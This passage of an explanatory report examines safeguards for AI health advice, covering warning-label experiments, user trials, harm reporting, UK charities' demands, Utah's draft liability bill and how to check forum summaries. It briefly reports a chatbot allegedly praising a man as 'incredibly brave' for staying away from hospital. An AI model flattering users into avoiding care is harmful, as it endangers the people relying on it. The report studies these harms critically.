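The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. They didn't reliably change how strongly people believed they were right or whether they intended to repair the relationship. The team had decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. For people's belief that they were right, the margins of error reach 0.19 and 0.20, so the stronger warnings may have had a slight benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm.

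Advice about a quarrel can overlap with medical advice. Scott Winters' lawyers allege that ChatGPT called him "incredibly brave" for staying away from hospital. A warning banner above that sentence might have lowered his opinion of ChatGPT without persuading him to go.

Telling people to be suspicious doesn't reliably help either. They can't check advice well if they don't know what would make it wrong. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check each piece of an AI's advice. Their decisions improved in one experiment, but in the other three there was no effect or a slight tendency to do worse.

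Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that address the particular symptom and say what to do about it. One of their examples tells a person with chest pain that it could be a heart attack and that they should call the emergency services. Such a warning is a better answer rather than a disclaimer, and it works only if the chatbot has recognised the emergency. It would not have helped the person with the headache, whose chatbot had already attributed the pain to eye strain.

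### Tests with real users before release

In the Oxford trial, people using a chatbot did no better than a control group, although the models did well alone. This result is the main argument for testing a system with the public before releasing it, which the paper recommends for any chatbot meant for health care. A company would give the new system to some people and the old one, or nothing, to others, and compare their decisions. Exam questions and simulated patients can't replace this test because they don't forget to mention symptoms, such as breathlessness, as real users can.

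This kind of test would also be a good way to try the other safeguards. Researchers could show half of the users a summary with counts and conditions and the other half a summary without them, then ask each person what they would do next.

The tests have to be repeated, since companies release models every few months and a result for one may not hold for the next. They are also too small to find rare harms. If each patient's risk of serious injury from using a chatbot is p, the chance of seeing no injuries among 1,300 patients is (1 − p)¹³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 1,300, or one in 430, so a trial of that size with no serious injuries is compatible with any risk below one in 430. OpenAI says 300 million people ask about health each week, and a risk of one in 430 would mean almost 700,000 serious injuries a week among them, a number that is surely far too high but that the trial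 couldn't rule out.

### Harm reports and access for researchers

Finding rare harms requires information from the people who use these systems. When a drug hurts someone, a doctor or patient can file a report, and regulators look for patterns that no single doctor could see. Menczer and his co-authors want a similar system for AI health advice. It would start with a right to one's own conversations, so that patients could show their doctors exactly what a chatbot had written, which the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw.

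Under a reporting system, users could report harmful exchanges to a body that collected and investigated them, and companies would have to disclose those their own staff or software had flagged. The MS Society got an AI Overview corrected only because it came across the error by chance, and a reporting system could catch errors that no charity notices.

Like forum posts, these reports would not show how often chatbots cause harm, but they could still be useful. Forty reports of a chatbot recommending water for newborn babies would be enough to justify fixing the answer, however many parents had received it. Missing reports are a bigger problem. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a man about a change in his bowels and his doctor finds cancer a year later, he may never connect the diagnosis with the conversation.

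Menczer and his co-authors don't expect companies to report their own failures fully, so they also want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems people use, in every language those systems serve. They note that the European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, and that the platforms have fallen well short. Access would also expose some of the most private things people write, so the law would have to specify who could see the conversations and under what protections.

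Most of these safeguards need no new law. The four researchers call the harms "invisible by choice" and believe that every major AI company could build the reporting and access tools today.

### What the British charities asked for

On 2 November 2026, 115 British health organisations, including Cancer Research UK, Macmillan Cancer Support and the British Heart Foundation, sent an open letter to the new minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. They asked the government to bring together AI companies, regulators, the health service and patients' groups to agree minimum safety standards, and to monitor how AI health information affects patient safety and health inequalities.

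Besides the approved sources, the Patient Information Forum lists three other requests from the signatories: guidance on high-risk subjects where a system should direct people to trusted services, clear routes to the NHS and specialist charities, and compulsory warnings that health information is AI-generated and may be wrong. The first two fit the evidence fairly well, since a frightened person with chest pain needs a telephone number more than an explanation. The third resembles the kind of label that had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

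The signatories have interests of their own. The forum runs the quality mark it wants the government to build on, and charities lose website visitors when people read only an AI answer. Their requests may still be right, but these interests are a reason to have someone else decide which sources qualify, and to make sure that a small charity for a rare disease can afford to apply.

The list also doesn't set a standard that a company could pass or fail. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, gave the example of software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He asked whether 95% accuracy would be good enough, or 80%, or 70%, and said nobody knows. Tanner (2026) quotes him in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. American state legislators aren't waiting for an answer. They introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of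 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

### Utah's draft and the question of who pays

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, published one of the most detailed American proposals, a draft bill for the 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet and could change, since the office has asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its contents.

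The draft sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides.

| Class | What the system does | Condition for using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis | A licensed clinician must decide before anything happens |
| Directive | Acts before a clinician reviews it, following an approved protocol | A temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits |
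| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | The same kind of agreement |

Review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the software ran, and letting the output go ahead unless somebody stops it don't qualify. Nor does review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output properly. Under this definition, a hospital can't count one doctor approving hundreds of AI summaries a day as meaningful review, but it also loses much of the saving that made the software attractive.

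The draft presumes that a clinician who acts on a wrong output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient's lawyer can try to prove otherwise. The presumption matters for omissions because they give the clinician little to notice. If an AI summary leaves out that a patient is being assessed for a kidney transplant, for example, the doctor who relied on it may well be protected. The presumption doesn't cover the hospital or the developer, so the patient could still bring claims against them.

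The rule is stricter for systems that act before anyone reviews them. Whoever controls the system counts as a health care provider and can face a malpractice claim. A patient can recover the full amount from any one of those responsible, including the developer. No agreement with the state can waive this. Tanatarova adds that patients would have to be told when a clinic uses certain systems.

Juries would decide what a reasonable clinician should have noticed, and they may be unpredictable. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. When participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the figure fell to 48.8%. A doctor worried about such verdicts might follow every AI warning and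 order scans that patients don't need.

The American Medical Association also wants to divide responsibility, and assigns separate duties to doctors, developers and health care organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

It is unclear how much Utah's rules would help someone who types symptoms into ChatGPT at home. A chatbot that tells users what is wrong with them might count as diagnosing without review, but OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't designed to replace a provider. A Reddit summary that suggests kratom resembles clinical care even less.

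For consumer products, Menczer and his co-authors propose extending doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. They would also remove any protection that harmful AI health content has under Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether that law covers AI answers, because the user's question helps shape them.

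Menczer and his co-authors report that in May 2026 a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating untrue statements about particular publishers that had appeared in AI Overviews. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite their sources, and it rejected the argument that advising people to verify the results removes Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputations, not health. Disclaimers seem to do little to protect readers, and they would do little to shield companies from liability if other courts followed the ruling.

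### How to check one sentence from a forum summary

Until any of these proposals takes effect, readers have to do some checking themselves. Suppose a 70-year-old man who gets leg cramps at night reads in a forum summary that "many people found that magnesium stopped their leg cramps." He opens the thread and asks five questions.

| Question | What he finds |
| --- | --- |
| Who said it? | A pregnant woman, a marathon runner, and a man repeating what his sister told him |
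| About which condition? | Cramps in pregnancy, cramps after races, and the sister's cramps, which nobody explains |
| How many people? | Two describing their own experience, and one at second hand |
| Which replies disagreed? | A woman who took it for two months and got only diarrhoea, and a man with kidney disease whose doctor had told him to avoid it |
| What does a clinical source say? | Magnesium is unlikely to help older people with night cramps, the evidence in pregnancy is mixed, and it can build up to dangerous levels in people whose kidneys work poorly |

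A fair version of the sentence would read, "A pregnant woman and a runner said magnesium stopped their cramps, one person said it didn't help, and one had been told to avoid it because of kidney disease." Nobody in the thread was an older man with cramps at night, so this evidence gives such a man no reason to buy magnesium, and he has good reason to avoid it if his kidneys are weak.

If the summary has no link to the thread, he can't answer the first four questions and should check the sentence with a pharmacist. Naheed Ali, the Miami physician, advises people never to change, stop or double a medicine because of an AI answer without asking a pharmacist or doctor first (Tanatarova).

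The check works only on sentences in the summary. To find out what is missing, Ali suggests asking the AI for a range of possible causes and for the warning signs that mean a person should get medical care. For leg cramps, one warning sign is pain in one calf that is also swollen, warm or red, which can be a blood clot and needs medical attention the same day.
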